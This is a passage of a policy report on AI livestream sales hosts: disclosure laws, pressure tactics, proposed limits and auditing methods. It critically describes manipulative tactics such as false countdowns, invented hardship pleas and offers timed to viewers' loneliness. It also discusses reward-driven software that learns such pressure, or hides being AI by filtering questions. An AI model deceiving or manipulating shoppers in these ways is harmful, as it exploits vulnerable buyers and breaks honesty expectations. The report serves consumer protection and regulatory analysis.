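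Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount is the limit, so a shop that turns over €500,000 a year faces at most €15,000. Platforms that only carry the stream have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. China gives platforms a much larger role in enforcement.

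### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires a business that makes an advertisement for its goods or services to disclose conspicuously that a "synthetic performer" appears in it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the law's biggest supporter was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, while advertising groups said it would create uncertainty about compliance.

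The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) doesn't mention livestreams, but it applies to advertisements "in any medium or media", which very likely includes live sales pitches. It requires a notice only when the AI performer is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". An invented host with a realistic face therefore needs a notice, but a clone of a recognisable host such as Luo Yonghao doesn't. This exemption is odd for shoppers, who are most likely to trust a familiar face. It may still make sense in a law about replacing actors with software, since recognisable people have other legal rights over their image.

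| AI host | EU notice | New York notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, realistic, answers viewers | Yes, under both duties | Yes |
| Invented, realistic, only reads a script | Yes, as a deep fake | Yes |
| Recognisable clone, with permission | Yes | No |
| Cartoon animal that answers viewers | Yes, for those who interact | Probably not |
| Realistic voice without a picture | Probably | No, audio advertisements are exempt |

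The law also exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer, and promotions for films, games and similar works if the performer appears the same way in the work itself. Neither exemption would cover an AI host that sells jackets. Television stations, streaming services and other media that only carry an advertisement are exempt too.

Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) lists several things the statute leaves open, including what "conspicuous" means and what counts as one violation. Thirty days of unlabelled daily streams would cost $146,000 if each stream is a separate violation, but $1,000 if they all count as one. The advertisers' complaint about uncertainty is partly fair, though a merchant can avoid the problem by showing a large notice.

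The duty also applies only to a business that actually knows about the synthetic performer. The operator of an AI host can hardly claim not to know, but a brand might if its agency switched to one without telling it. Croke Fairchild warns that careful records can give a business the knowledge that triggers the duty, though the firm still advises keeping them. The law therefore gives brands a slight incentive not to ask whether a host is AI.

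As of the end of August 2026, the firm knew of no official guidance on the law and no major lawsuit against it. The federal government, which has ordered its lawyers to contest state AI laws, could challenge it, and so could advertisers who argue that a compulsory notice violates free speech.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced on 2 September, would require the notice to stay visible as long as the performer is on screen, which would suit livestreams well. The bill would also extend the duty to copies of recognisable people but exempt authorised ones, so a lawful celebrity clone would still need no notice. Operators of unauthorised clones would have to show one, but they are unlikely to do so.

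### A stream that people join halfway

Unlike a film audience, most viewers of a livestream that runs all night join after the start and miss a notice shown only then. Under the Commission's guidelines, an opening notice is not enough if people are likely to miss the beginning, and the deployer should add later notices where possible.

"Later ones" could still leave long gaps. If the host says once every five minutes that it is an AI, a viewer who stays for one minute has a one-in-five chance of hearing it. Text that stays on the screen is there whenever that viewer looks. A short spoken line is also worth adding for people who listen while they cook or who can't read the text. At five seconds every five minutes, it takes up less than 2% of the airtime.

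The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on AI labels proposed a persistent icon for real-time video, with a disclaimer at the beginning, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes*. The final code, published in June 2026, asks for video labels at the start and at intervals, and for repeated spoken reminders in long audio, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. The draft's version is better for a sales stream, because a shopper can arrive, buy and leave between two labels.

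The EU also offers an optional icon. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that labels with clear text did better than icons alone in user tests. This is the most direct evidence on label design cited here, although it covers whether people notice and understand a label, not whether it affects what they buy. The code suggests an unobstructed spot in the top-right corner. In a shopping app, the operator would first have to check that no coupon or comment covers that spot.

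There is less guidance on size and contrast. The New York bill has a useful model in its separate part on political advertising, which requires text no smaller than the other text on the screen. For sales streams, a rule could require the AI notice to match the price in size and contrast. Merchants make prices easy to read on every phone, so the notice would be legible too, and an inspector could check it without measuring pixels.

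People stop seeing a permanent notice because it never changes, an effect the Commission calls "banner blindness". Two extra notices could reach viewers when they are paying attention, one when they first open the comment box and one on the order page before payment. Neither would interrupt other viewers. The order-page notice must be added to the earlier ones, not replace them, because on its own it would be the kind of late disclosure that helped the telephone seller so much.

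Viewers can also ask whether the host is AI. The Commission says providers must design a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it. Ottilie's Twitch version filters words such as "model", so it would have trouble meeting that standard. In a busy room the host ignores most comments, so the software should move this question to the front of the queue. One spoken answer informs everyone listening. If viewers keep asking as a joke, written replies would be enough until the next spoken reminder.

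### When the notice fails

Some viewers will miss any notice or not know what it means. The 79-year-old who travelled across China after watching Xiao Hai's videos could not read, so larger letters would not have helped her. Others take "AI-generated" for a technical remark about the picture. "This is not a real person" is clearer, and the host should say it aloud. The Commission expects periodic reminders when older people or children use a system, when it gives health advice, or when users may become attached to it. An overnight host selling supplements could meet all three conditions.

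Still, a label will not stop a viewer who understands it and wants to help the boy anyway. In such cases, banning the false plea is more promising than improving the label.

In all three places, a seller who labels the host as AI is still legally responsible for deceiving viewers. Chinese operators remain liable for false claims, the Commission says that compliance with Article 50 doesn't make a use lawful, and Croke Fairchild stresses that labelling an AI "customer" doesn't make a fake testimonial legal. But an operator may treat the label as permission to mislead, and deceived buyers may blame themselves because they were warned, and so be less inclined to complain. Regulators can reduce that risk by never accepting the label as a defence to a false statement.

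A more difficult objection is that labelling some AI hosts can make viewers trust the unlabelled ones more. Suppose 20 of 100 rooms have AI hosts that viewers can't tell from people. With no labels, a sensible viewer would put the chance that any given host is AI at 20%. If 15 of the 20 then add a label, only five of the 85 unlabelled hosts are AI, or about 6%. The viewer is now right to trust unlabelled hosts more, which benefits the five AI hosts without labels, and this benefit grows as more of the other AI hosts comply.

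This is a reason to look for missing labels rather than give up on labels, since 15 rooms in the example have become more honest. It is also a reason not to put the same notice on every stream in which AI helped with the script, because viewers would learn to ignore a notice that also appeared on streams with human hosts.

### A model notice

The on-screen text could read: "AI host, not a real person. Software writes its answers. It works for [shop] and has not used these products." The spoken version can be shorter: "I'm an AI host working for [shop], and I haven't used these products."

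The notice has to describe the particular host accurately. If a performer answers viewers through an artificial face, it should read "AI-generated figure, with a person answering". For an authorised clone, it should read "AI copy of [name], used with permission".

| Part of the rule | Requirement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Words, with an icon only as an addition | EU user tests |
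| Content | All four facts | Judgment; the Xiao Hai and contact lens cases show what a bare AI label leaves out |
| Written notice | On screen throughout, uncovered, as large and clear as the price | Late arrivals make permanence necessary; the size is judgment |
| Spoken notice | At the start and every five minutes | Judgment, in line with the EU code's call for repetition |
| Personal notice | At a viewer's first comment and before payment | Judgment; the telephone experiment shows that late notice alone protects sales |
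| Direct question | A plain "yes, I'm an AI" before any more selling | EU guidance and judgment; no sales experiment |

If the full text is too long for a small phone, "AI host, not a real person, works for [shop]" should stay on the screen, and the rest can appear when the viewer enters, comments or orders. A platform could improve the five-minute interval by trying two, five and fifteen minutes in different rooms and asking buyers afterwards who or what they thought had been talking to them.

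## Sales pressure and time limits

A rule that requires AI hosts to be labeled can't stop sales pressure from harming viewers, because those who read the label still hear the countdown. 深圳新闻网 opens its account of China's livestream rules with a tired viewer who hears "last three orders" and "countdown starts" late at night, buys something, and wonders a few days later whether he needed it. The scene is an illustration of this harm, not a documented case.

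### How each kind of pressure works

A countdown discourages waiting, since a shopper who thinks about a jacket overnight will lose the coupon. This works even when the deadline is genuine. In a small experiment in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy (2010) gave people certificates for a treat at a café. Of those with three weeks to use them, 31% did, compared with 6% of those with two months. A deadline can therefore help people do something they already want to, but a five-minute deadline leaves no time to compare prices. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the countdown in a sales livestream and counted the orders.

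Countdowns are particularly likely to be false when an AI host repeats its script. Ottilie, the skincare host, repeats its pitches about every ten minutes. If one pitch included the line "this price ends in five minutes", the line would air about 144 times a day and could be true at most once.

The evidence for low-stock warnings is better, though it comes from an ordinary shopping site. In *Learning from Inventory Availability Information* (2019), Ruomeng Cui, Dennis Zhang and Achal Bassamboo studied Amazon's lightning deals, which show what share of the stock shoppers have already claimed. They changed that share for a random subset of deals and also followed more than 23,000 others. A 10% increase in past claims led to about 2% more additions to shopping baskets in the next hour. Good product ratings strengthened the effect and deep discounts weakened it, which suggests that shoppers took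 the claims partly as a sign of quality. A false stock warning may therefore mislead shoppers about how long they can wait and how good the product is.

A low-stock warning can also be literally true and still mislead. A merchant with 5,000 jackets can release them 50 at a time, so the host can truthfully announce "only three left" 100 times.

Notices of other viewers' purchases work much like the Amazon figure, and they leave out what happens afterward. If 100 people order a jacket and 40 return it, viewers see 100 purchases and no returns. Han Kun's lawyers also list faked sales data as a common way to make a product look popular.

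Lotteries keep people in the room until the draw, and the host can keep selling while they wait. If 2,000 viewers have an equal chance of winning a 100-yuan prize, each chance is worth 0.05 yuan on average, which is little return for a 15-minute wait. The best evidence is the 17% rise in units sold at the online grocer, but it comes from only one shop.

Repeated calls to click give an undecided viewer many chances to give in. If each call had a 1% chance of producing an order, an invented figure, and the host made one call a minute, the chance of at least one order would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n calls, or 26% after half an hour and 84% after three hours. This overstates the effect, because someone who has ignored 50 calls probably isn't interested. Nobody seems to have measured how repeated calls change the chance of an order in a livestream, although a platform could do so by varying how often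 its AI hosts make them.

### Returns as a sign of regret

If pressure makes people buy things they don't want, we would expect more returns. Feng, Rong and colleagues (2024), in *When Persuasion Is Too Persuasive*, tested a version of this idea with data from a leading Chinese livestream seller. They compared live sessions with reruns, in which viewers saw the same pitch but could not interact with the host. Buyers returned more from the live sessions, and the difference grew with the amount of interaction.

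An increase of one standard deviation in interaction raised the return rate by as much as 11.68 percentage points, more than 30% of the average rate, so the average must have been below 39%. If it was 38%, a merchant would keep 62 of every 100 orders in a typical session and about 50 in a much livelier one. The livelier session would need roughly 123 orders for the merchant to keep 62.

The effect was stronger for experienced hosts, who are presumably better at persuading, and for cheaper products, even though people often don't bother to return cheap items.

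This is the best evidence that persuasion in livestreams leads to purchases people regret, but it has two limits. The seller did not randomly assign viewers to live sessions or reruns, so people who watched live may already have been more impulsive. Feng and colleagues measured interaction as a whole, which includes jokes and useful answers as well as countdowns.

The AI assistant in the 2021 trial also interacted with shoppers, yet it lowered the return rate. Both results can hold if returns depend on the content of the interaction, since answering a shopper's private question about a product is quite different from exciting a whole audience. An AI host that only reads a script is closer to a rerun. One that answers comments could resemble either the assistant or the host who excites the audience, depending on how the operator sets it up.

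Returns are an imperfect measure of regret. People also send things back because the size is wrong, the parcel arrived damaged or the description was false. Some order two sizes to try on, or add an item to reach a discount threshold and return it later. Free return postage makes all of these returns more likely. Researchers comparing pressure tactics should therefore use the same product, price and returns policy. They should also ask buyers who kept the product whether they would buy it again, since many people keep things they don't want.

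Investment performance is another measure of whether buyers are worse off. In *Social Media Livestreaming*, deHaan, Huang and colleagues analysed more than 27,000 livestreams by Chinese mutual funds. Money often flowed in within minutes of a stream's start. The streams strengthened investors' tendency to buy funds that had recently done well, and performance tended to fall sharply afterwards. People who bought in response would have earned more from an index fund, or even from holding cash. Choosing a fund is very different from choosing clothes, but the study shows that buyers can lose money through a livestream without returning anything.

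### What the seven-day return right repairs

Article 25 of China's consumer protection law lets people return most online purchases within seven days of delivery without giving a reason. This is a good remedy for viewers who don't want what they bought, because they can think calmly at home and the seller has to refund them.

The right to return goods doesn't cover custom-made goods, fresh food or downloaded software, and the buyer usually pays the postage unless the seller has agreed to. If returning a 30-yuan product costs 10 yuan, the buyer loses a third of the money and the time spent on the return. The right also helps only people who realise their mistake within a week. Xiao Hai's customers thought they were helping a poor boy, so they had no reason to send back the oil.

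Sellers can also make returns harder. On 10 November 2026, the day before the Double 11 shopping festival, Taobao Live, Douyin and other platforms joined 12 large talent agencies in a pledge organised by Zhejiang's market regulator. According to *浙江发布直播企业"三有三不"合规倡议* (李心怡, 2026), they promised not to unreasonably obstruct seven-day returns, raise prices before cutting them, or create health anxiety among older people. They also promised to check scripts in advance. These promises are sensible but voluntary, and the reported terms do not limit countdowns or how long a host may urge viewers to buy.

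### Shanghai's limit of half a session

Shanghai's standard for livestream rooms, DB31/T 1711-2026, limits talk urging viewers to order to no more than half of a session. *上海发布直播电商品质规范 数字人直播须持续标识* (ITBear科技资讯, 2026) reports that the city issued the standard on 30 September 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The city's commerce commission and market regulator proposed it, and a trade association for online shopping led the drafting. The standard applies to both human and AI hosts.

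The standard is a recommendation and is not binding on its own. Regulators may still refer to it when enforcing other rules, and companies may attach it to contracts. A brand could, for example, refuse to pay an agency whose host exceeded the limit. The national livestream measures are binding but seem to contain no comparable cap.

Press accounts don't define order-urging talk, and the limit means little without a definition. Ottilie is well below the limit if only the close of each pitch counts and takes up a quarter of the pitch, but almost any sales host is above it if every sentence that recommends the product counts. A workable definition would cover speech that gives a reason to buy now or tells viewers to act, such as "the coupon ends soon", "only ten left" and "click the link". It would exclude "this cream suits dry skin", which is a reason to buy at any time.

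A limit on speaking time also misses short warnings and anything on the screen, such as a flashing countdown. "Last three!" takes about a second to say, so a host could repeat it every minute and use less than 2% of the session.

The biggest problem with applying the limit to AI hosts is that their sessions can be very long. *上海推出全國首個電商直播品質標準 規範選品、推銷及AI主播標示* (星島日報, 2026) describes the limit as a cumulative total for the whole stream. A human host who sells for four hours may spend two of them urging people to buy. An AI host on air for 24 hours may do so for 12 hours without a pause, and a viewer who stays for 30 minutes may hear nothing else. If the stream runs continuously for a month, the limit allows 15 days of urging.

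An operator would also choose the busiest hours for urging viewers to order. Suppose a room averages 1,000 viewers for 12 hours of the day and 100 for the other 12. A host that urges viewers only in the busy half keeps within the limit, yet that half accounts for 12,000 of the day's 13,200 viewing hours, or 91%.

### A rolling window and a personal cap

A rolling window would close this gap. The rule could allow two minutes of order-urging talk in any ten-minute period, wherever that period starts, so that an operator could not save up the quiet time for the night. A personal cap would instead count how much pressure each viewer has met that day in all rooms, and stop at, say, 20 minutes. This is the most order-urging talk a viewer could hear under each rule:

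| Length of visit | Half of a 24-hour session | Two minutes in any ten | 20 minutes per viewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | 36 minutes | 20 minutes |

The window protects ordinary visitors best, while the personal cap protects people who stay for hours or move from room to room. Neither helps someone who happens to visit only for the two minutes with the most urging. If each burst were limited to 30 seconds and followed by at least a minute without urging, that person would face at most one minute of urging.

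The personal cap is harder to apply because everyone in a room hears the same host, who can't stop the countdown for one viewer but not the others. The platform could hide timers, purchase notices and coupon pop-ups from a viewer who has reached the cap, and stop recommending more sales rooms. This requires a record of what each person watches. Most shopping platforms already have one, but they should not use the rule to justify keeping it longer. The window needs no personal data, so it is the better place to start.

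### Reminders to take a break

Rules for companion chatbots instead require reminders during long conversations. The December 2025 draft of China's humanlike-interaction measures called for a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use, though the final version of the measures probably excludes most sales hosts. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions also uses a three-hour interval but requires only a reminder that the user is not talking to a person.

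These intervals suit a long private conversation better than shopping. Someone who watches six rooms for 25 minutes each spends two and a half hours being sold to without reaching two hours in any one room, so the platform would have to add up the time across rooms. Time is also only part of the problem, since a person can spend a month's food budget in ten minutes.

Evidence from online gambling suggests that reminders alone do little. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths compared slot machine sessions before and after a website added a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games (*Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*, 2014). With the message, about nine times as many sessions ended at that point, but these were still only around 1% of the sessions that reached it.

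Limits that people set for themselves seem to work better. *Digital Addiction* (Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who received a tool for limiting their future screen time used social media and other tempting apps about 16% less. A shopping app could let users limit their time in sales rooms and their spending in the same way. It could ask them to set these limits in the afternoon, when they are more likely to choose sensible ones than at two in the morning.

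The app itself should show any reminder about viewing time, because a sales host could easily turn "you have been watching for an hour" into a reason to stay for the next prize draw.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A ban on manipulation needs a definition that operators can apply before a stream starts. Under one definition that fits these cases, a host manipulates a viewer if two conditions are met. First, the host makes an order more likely by using a false belief, or a weakness or mood that the operator or its software has singled out. Second, the tactic would lose most of its effect if the viewer understood it. Persuasion, by contrast, gives the viewer true information relevant to the purchase, such as a low price that really ends tonight.

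Constant repetition of true statements falls between the two. A viewer who understands why the host keeps saying "click the link" may still give in from tiredness. It is better to call this pressure and limit how much of it is allowed than to broaden the definition of manipulation to include it.

Two EU laws limit sales pressure. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that does so by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers all kinds of sellers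 and lists practices that are always unfair, with no need to prove harm.

| Tactic | Under the definition above | AI Act, Article 5 | Unfair practices directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon that really ends tonight | Persuasion | Allowed | Allowed |
| True stock warning every minute | Pressure | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, unless it amounts to harassment |
| "Ends in five minutes", repeated all night | Manipulation | Banned only with significant harm | Always banned |
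| "Ten more orders will save my job" | Manipulation, since the host has no job | Banned only with significant harm | Very likely always banned |
| Offer timed for when a viewer seems lonely | Manipulation | Banned only with significant harm | Possibly banned as undue influence |

The older directive is much more useful against ordinary sales tricks. A person who overpays 34 yuan for cooking oil has hardly suffered significant harm, and it is unclear how far a regulator could add up thousands of such losses under Article 5. The directive bans false claims of limited availability outright. It also bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy, even when that is true. The ban on false deadlines has already been enforced against software. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined the games company Epic about €1.1 million, partly over misleading countdown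 timers in the shop of its game Fortnite.

Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a script used in a hundred livestreams could meet that part of the test even if it harms each viewer only slightly. Sellers can argue that viewers could avoid the harm by closing the app. That is a strong defense against a complaint about noise, but a weak one when the stock count is false, because viewers can't check it.

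Article 5 matters most for the last row of the table, particularly if the software learns to pick out isolated pensioners and one of them spends her savings. The article can apply even if the operator did not intend this, because it covers effects as well as objectives.

### What the software learns to do

An operator can ban every manipulative sentence and still reward the software for pressure. Baidu's controller, for example, earns rewards for orders and watch time, with no listed penalty for returns. Suppose it tries two styles for an hour each:

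| Style | Orders placed | Share returned | Orders kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant countdowns | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Answers, with one reminder per pitch | 80 | 30% | 56 |

A controller rewarded for orders placed will learn to use the countdowns, while one rewarded for orders kept will learn to answer questions, which also leaves the merchant with fewer parcels to handle. This result depends on the example's invented numbers. If countdowns bring in 100 orders and answering questions brings in 80, answering questions leads to more kept orders only if countdowns raise the return rate by more than 14 percentage points. The largest rise in the return rate that Feng and colleagues estimate for a one-standard-deviation increase in interaction is 11.68 points.

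The software won't have data on which orders buyers kept for about two weeks, but it could use early cancellations as a provisional signal and correct the reward later. A more serious problem is that the controller can raise the number of kept orders in bad ways, such as promoting fresh food because nobody can return it, or favouring older buyers who don't know how to send things back. The operator should count complaints and refunds as losses, compare products only with others that have the same return rights, and not let the controller target viewers by how likely they are to return things.

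The controller in a sales room should not be rewarded for watch time. Xie's research on AI assistants suggests that a useful answer often ends a visit, so a controller rewarded for watch time would learn to avoid giving useful answers.

### A viewer's history and mood

Every viewer hears the host, but coupons, pop-ups and replies to a named viewer can be tailored to one person. Tailoring can help the shopper. For example, if she bought trousers that fitted, the software can use their size to answer her question about a jacket.

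The same purchase history could show that she buys most after midnight and rarely returns anything. An offer timed for one in the morning because of this exploits a weakness and tells her nothing about the jacket. A survey mentioned earlier linked appealing AI hosts to stronger urges to buy among impulsive people, but no experiment described here measures what happens when a host targets them, so the case for a ban rests mainly on the definition of manipulation.

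Existing law covers only part of the problem. China's personal information law bans unreasonable price differences based on automated decisions and lets people refuse personalised marketing. The companies in the Zhejiang pledge also promised not to use data to charge loyal customers more. But a seller can charge everyone the same price and still time an offer for when a viewer is lonely. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in education, but shops may generally use it if they tell people and follow data protection law.

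A simple rule would let the host use a viewer's questions and details relevant to the product, such as her size, with her permission. It would ban the host from using inferred mood, loneliness, money trouble or impulsiveness to choose an offer or its timing. Ottilie's software may still classify a comment as sceptical or friendly to set the tone of one reply, but the operator should not store these labels and build a profile of which viewers give in easily.

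### Human hosts do it too

Rules against false claims about deadlines, stock and hardship should apply to every host, human or AI. Merchants will object that human hosts invented all these tactics. Chinese viewers know the shout of "three, two, one, link up" so well that ITBear uses it as shorthand for the whole style. A rule that stopped only AI hosts from lying about stock would make no sense, and it would give merchants a reason to use human hosts to lie instead.

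An AI host can make far more sales appeals than a human host. A human who urges viewers to buy once a minute for six hours makes 360 appeals a day, while an AI host that does the same around the clock in ten rooms makes 14,400. One badly chosen setting therefore affects far more people, and the AI host can press viewers to buy at hours when most human hosts have gone home. Each viewer hears only the room she is in, so she isn't under 40 times as much pressure. Agencies can also run human hosts in shifts, so the difference is one of degree.

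A better reason for stricter limits on AI hosts is that their operators can easily comply. A tired person can't keep track of a limit of two minutes in every ten while selling, but an operator can set it once in the software and copy it to every room. The same limit could apply to human hosts as a target, with some tolerance.

### Proposed limits

The numbers below are starting points. A platform could test them by randomly assigning AI-hosted rooms to different limits and comparing complaints, repeat purchases and orders kept after the return period.

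| Limit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| Every deadline must be real, and the same offer may not return for seven days | Moderate that deadlines speed up decisions; the seven days are judgment |
| Stock warnings must count everything the seller can supply at that price, not one batch | Moderate; field experiments on Amazon, none in livestreams |
| Purchase notices must be genuine and appear with the product's past return rate | Moderate that others' purchases influence buyers; the remedy is untested |
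| Prize draws must show the odds and the time of the draw, and must not require a purchase | Weak; one grocer shows that lotteries sell, and nobody has tested showing the odds |
| At most two minutes of order-urging talk or on-screen timers in any ten, in bursts of up to 30 seconds with a minute between them | Weak; the arithmetic favours a window, but the numbers are judgment |
| Platforms offer daily limits on time and spending that viewers set themselves, covering all sales rooms | Moderate; a randomised experiment on phones, not shopping |
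| Platforms show a reminder after an hour of sales streams in a day | Weak; gambling messages stopped very few sessions |
| Software earns rewards for orders kept, with losses for complaints, and none for watch time | Moderate that livelier selling raises returns; the remedy is untested |
| No use of inferred mood, loneliness, money trouble or impulsiveness to choose or time an offer | Weak on the size of the harm; the case is mainly one of principle |

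## How compliance could be audited

Chinese platforms already have to keep much of the evidence that an auditor of AI hosts would need. Article 16 of Order No. 117, the livestream measures, requires them to store:

- the replay of the stream and viewers' interactions
- a snapshot of the product page at the time of the order
- records of customer service, payment, delivery, returns and after-sales care

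They must keep these records for at least three years after the transaction is complete. An auditor can therefore hear what a host said about a cream, for example, compare it with the product page from that day, and see how many buyers returned the cream.

The article treats the replay as part of the transaction information. If an AI host sells nothing between three and four in the morning, no transaction starts the three-year period, so a platform could argue that it need not keep the replay of that hour. A replay may also leave out whatever the app draws over the video, such as coupon banners or the AI notice.

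### Records of the software

Article 27 requires room operators to keep records of how they reviewed their sales wording, and Article 31 requires records of corrections made on air. None of these articles mentions the software behind an AI host, so an auditor would need six more records:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a vendor's update changed the host's answers |
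| Instructions to the model | Whether the operator asked for invented experience, or banned words such as "model" |
| Product database, with dates | Whether a false claim came from the model or the merchant's own data |
| Reply log | What viewers asked, what the host answered and what a filter blocked |
| Optimization target | Whether the software earns rewards for orders placed, orders kept or watch time |
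| Change log | Who changed any of these, and when |

A merchant may correct the database before anyone investigates, so an auditor who hears a false claim from July needs the July version to find out where the claim came from.

Auditors need a log of the replies even if the model version is on record, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. At one reply a minute around the clock and about a kilobyte per exchange, three years of replies would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

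### Is the notice on the screen?

To check the AI notice, an auditor picks livestream rooms and times at random and records a minute of each stream on an ordinary phone to capture what a shopper sees. Text-recognition software checks every frame for the notice, compares its height with that of the price, and flags anything covering it. A person then reviews every failure and some of the passes, because the software may miss pale text or misread a compressed image.

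A room passes if the notice meets the national labelling standard and stays readable and uncovered for the whole minute. Under the rule proposed earlier, the notice must also be as large as the price. Wang Jun, a Beijing lawyer interviewed in *细化“显著标识”标准 完善全链条前端防护* (法治日报, 2026), says merchants often use small text in a corner to satisfy the requirement. A newspaper commentary, *善用AI提效，守住直播带货真实底线* (北京青年报, 2026), describes notices too small to read and merchants who leave them out.

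AI hosts that have no notice are harder to find, because the auditor first has to establish that the host is AI. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), trained coders examined 500 posts from four social media platforms. On most of the sample, pairs of coders agreed on 79% to 98% of the main judgments. But the coders found no clear sign of AI in five posts that carried the platform's own AI label.

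Detection software would also wrongly flag some human hosts. Suppose 200 of 10,200 unlabelled rooms use AI hosts, and the software catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the human hosts. It would flag 190 AI hosts and 500 people, so almost three in four flagged hosts would be human. Operators therefore need a way to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for human-made content mislabelled as AI.

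Chinese rules offer a simpler test, because operators must report human hosts to the platform before each stream. If a sales room has a presenter but no registered human host and no AI notice, the operator has probably broken either the reporting rule or the AI labelling rule. An operator could still register an employee who never appears, so a platform should sometimes check that the presenter on screen is the registered person.

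### What audits of AI labels have found

No published audit seems to have tested AI notices in sales livestreams, but several have tested labels on social media posts. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, uploaded posts it had generated with AI, so every one should have received a label. The research group AI Forensics looked for AI images in search results. Rijsbosch and colleagues used both methods.

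| Audit | What it covered | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI images found in search results | About half on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |
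| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found through searches on topics such as war and elections | 33% |

Labelling seems to be improving. In March, Indicator found labels on 15 of 105 images on Instagram. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues found them on 14 of 17 uploads there. But the two tests used different AI tools, and the second had a small sample.

Uploads are an easy test, because the files come straight from the AI tool with their embedded labels mostly intact. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in searches are closer to what viewers see. Only 14 of those 43 had a label, and with so few posts, the true share of labelled deepfakes could be from about 20% to 47%.

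An audit of AI hosts needs both controlled tests and recordings of real broadcasts. A platform or regulator could run an unlabelled AI host in a closed test room to see whether the platform's monitoring detects it. An outside researcher couldn't lawfully do this in a public sales room in China, but could record rooms that are already on air.

### Labels that users can pay to remove

In November 2026, 宋 asked a popular AI video tool for a clip of actors selling goods in a trustworthy setting, such as a hospital or laboratory. The tool produced 27 seconds of video and let the user keep the "AI-generated" mark on export or pay extra to hide it. *“虚拟专家”批量上线，谁在隐藏AI标识* (中国青年报, 2026) had reported a similar export option in July.

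Offering content without a visible label isn't necessarily illegal, since Article 9 of China's labelling measures lets a provider do so at the user's request. The user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must log who received the content and keep the log for at least six months. A regulator could compare this log with the accounts that now sell without a notice, but it might have only six months before the log is deleted.

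Providers that leave out the labels break the rules. In November 2025 the internet regulator acted against apps that exported AI content without visible labels or failed to check for embedded ones, according to Bird & Bird. The penalties included removal from app stores.

Embedded labels often disappear even when no one tries to remove them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the labels were gone. The ones that remained were those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. Google's is a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself, which can survive when software compresses the video and discards the data stored alongside it.

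A livestream is compressed at least once before it reaches the viewer, which can remove an embedded label, so a missing label is not evidence that the host is human. *AI Watermarking* (2026) also describes the tagging of AI content as limited but growing, and most common for images. It would be more reliable to have the operator declare an AI host when opening the room. The platform could then display a notice that the host is AI, where the operator cannot cover it.

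### Do the spoken claims match the product file?

In a livestream for a company's shop in Beijing's Changping district, an AI host said that an ordinary food could improve immunity. The regulator fined the company 5,000 yuan. 法治日报 describes this as the first such case in the city since the livestream measures took effect.

To find claims like this, an auditor needs a transcript, the product file as it stood that day, and the licences and test reports that support it. Software can check each claim in the transcript using the method already described for shopping assistants, but first-person claims need the test for what an AI host may say.

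A host passes if nothing it says contradicts the documents and a document supports every claim about health, safety, materials or price. The market regulator's non-binding guide for Shenzhen, *深圳市直播带货合规指引*, has thresholds an auditor could program directly. A host may call knitwear "pure cashmere" only if it is at least 95% cashmere and the rest is wool. Claims that clothes are antibacterial or block ultraviolet light need a test report.

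The merchant's own product file isn't enough for this check. If the Changping company had written "improves immunity" in its file, the host's claim would have matched the file and still been illegal.

Transcripts also contain errors, especially when music is playing or several people speak. To prepare training data for a model that analyses sales streams, *TLive-Omni* (2026) ran several speech-recognition systems on the same audio and chose the text by vote. An auditor could do the same and have a person review the disagreements. An AI host's replies exist as text before the software speaks them, so the auditor can search the reply log instead of a transcript and listen to a sample of the audio to check that the log is complete.

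Sellers may also disguise forbidden claims. *Chinese Morph Resolution in E-commerce Live Streaming Scenarios* (2025) uses material from health streams on Douyin to study "morphs", substitute words that speakers use to get past censorship. A filter that searches for the name of a disease would miss a nickname for it.

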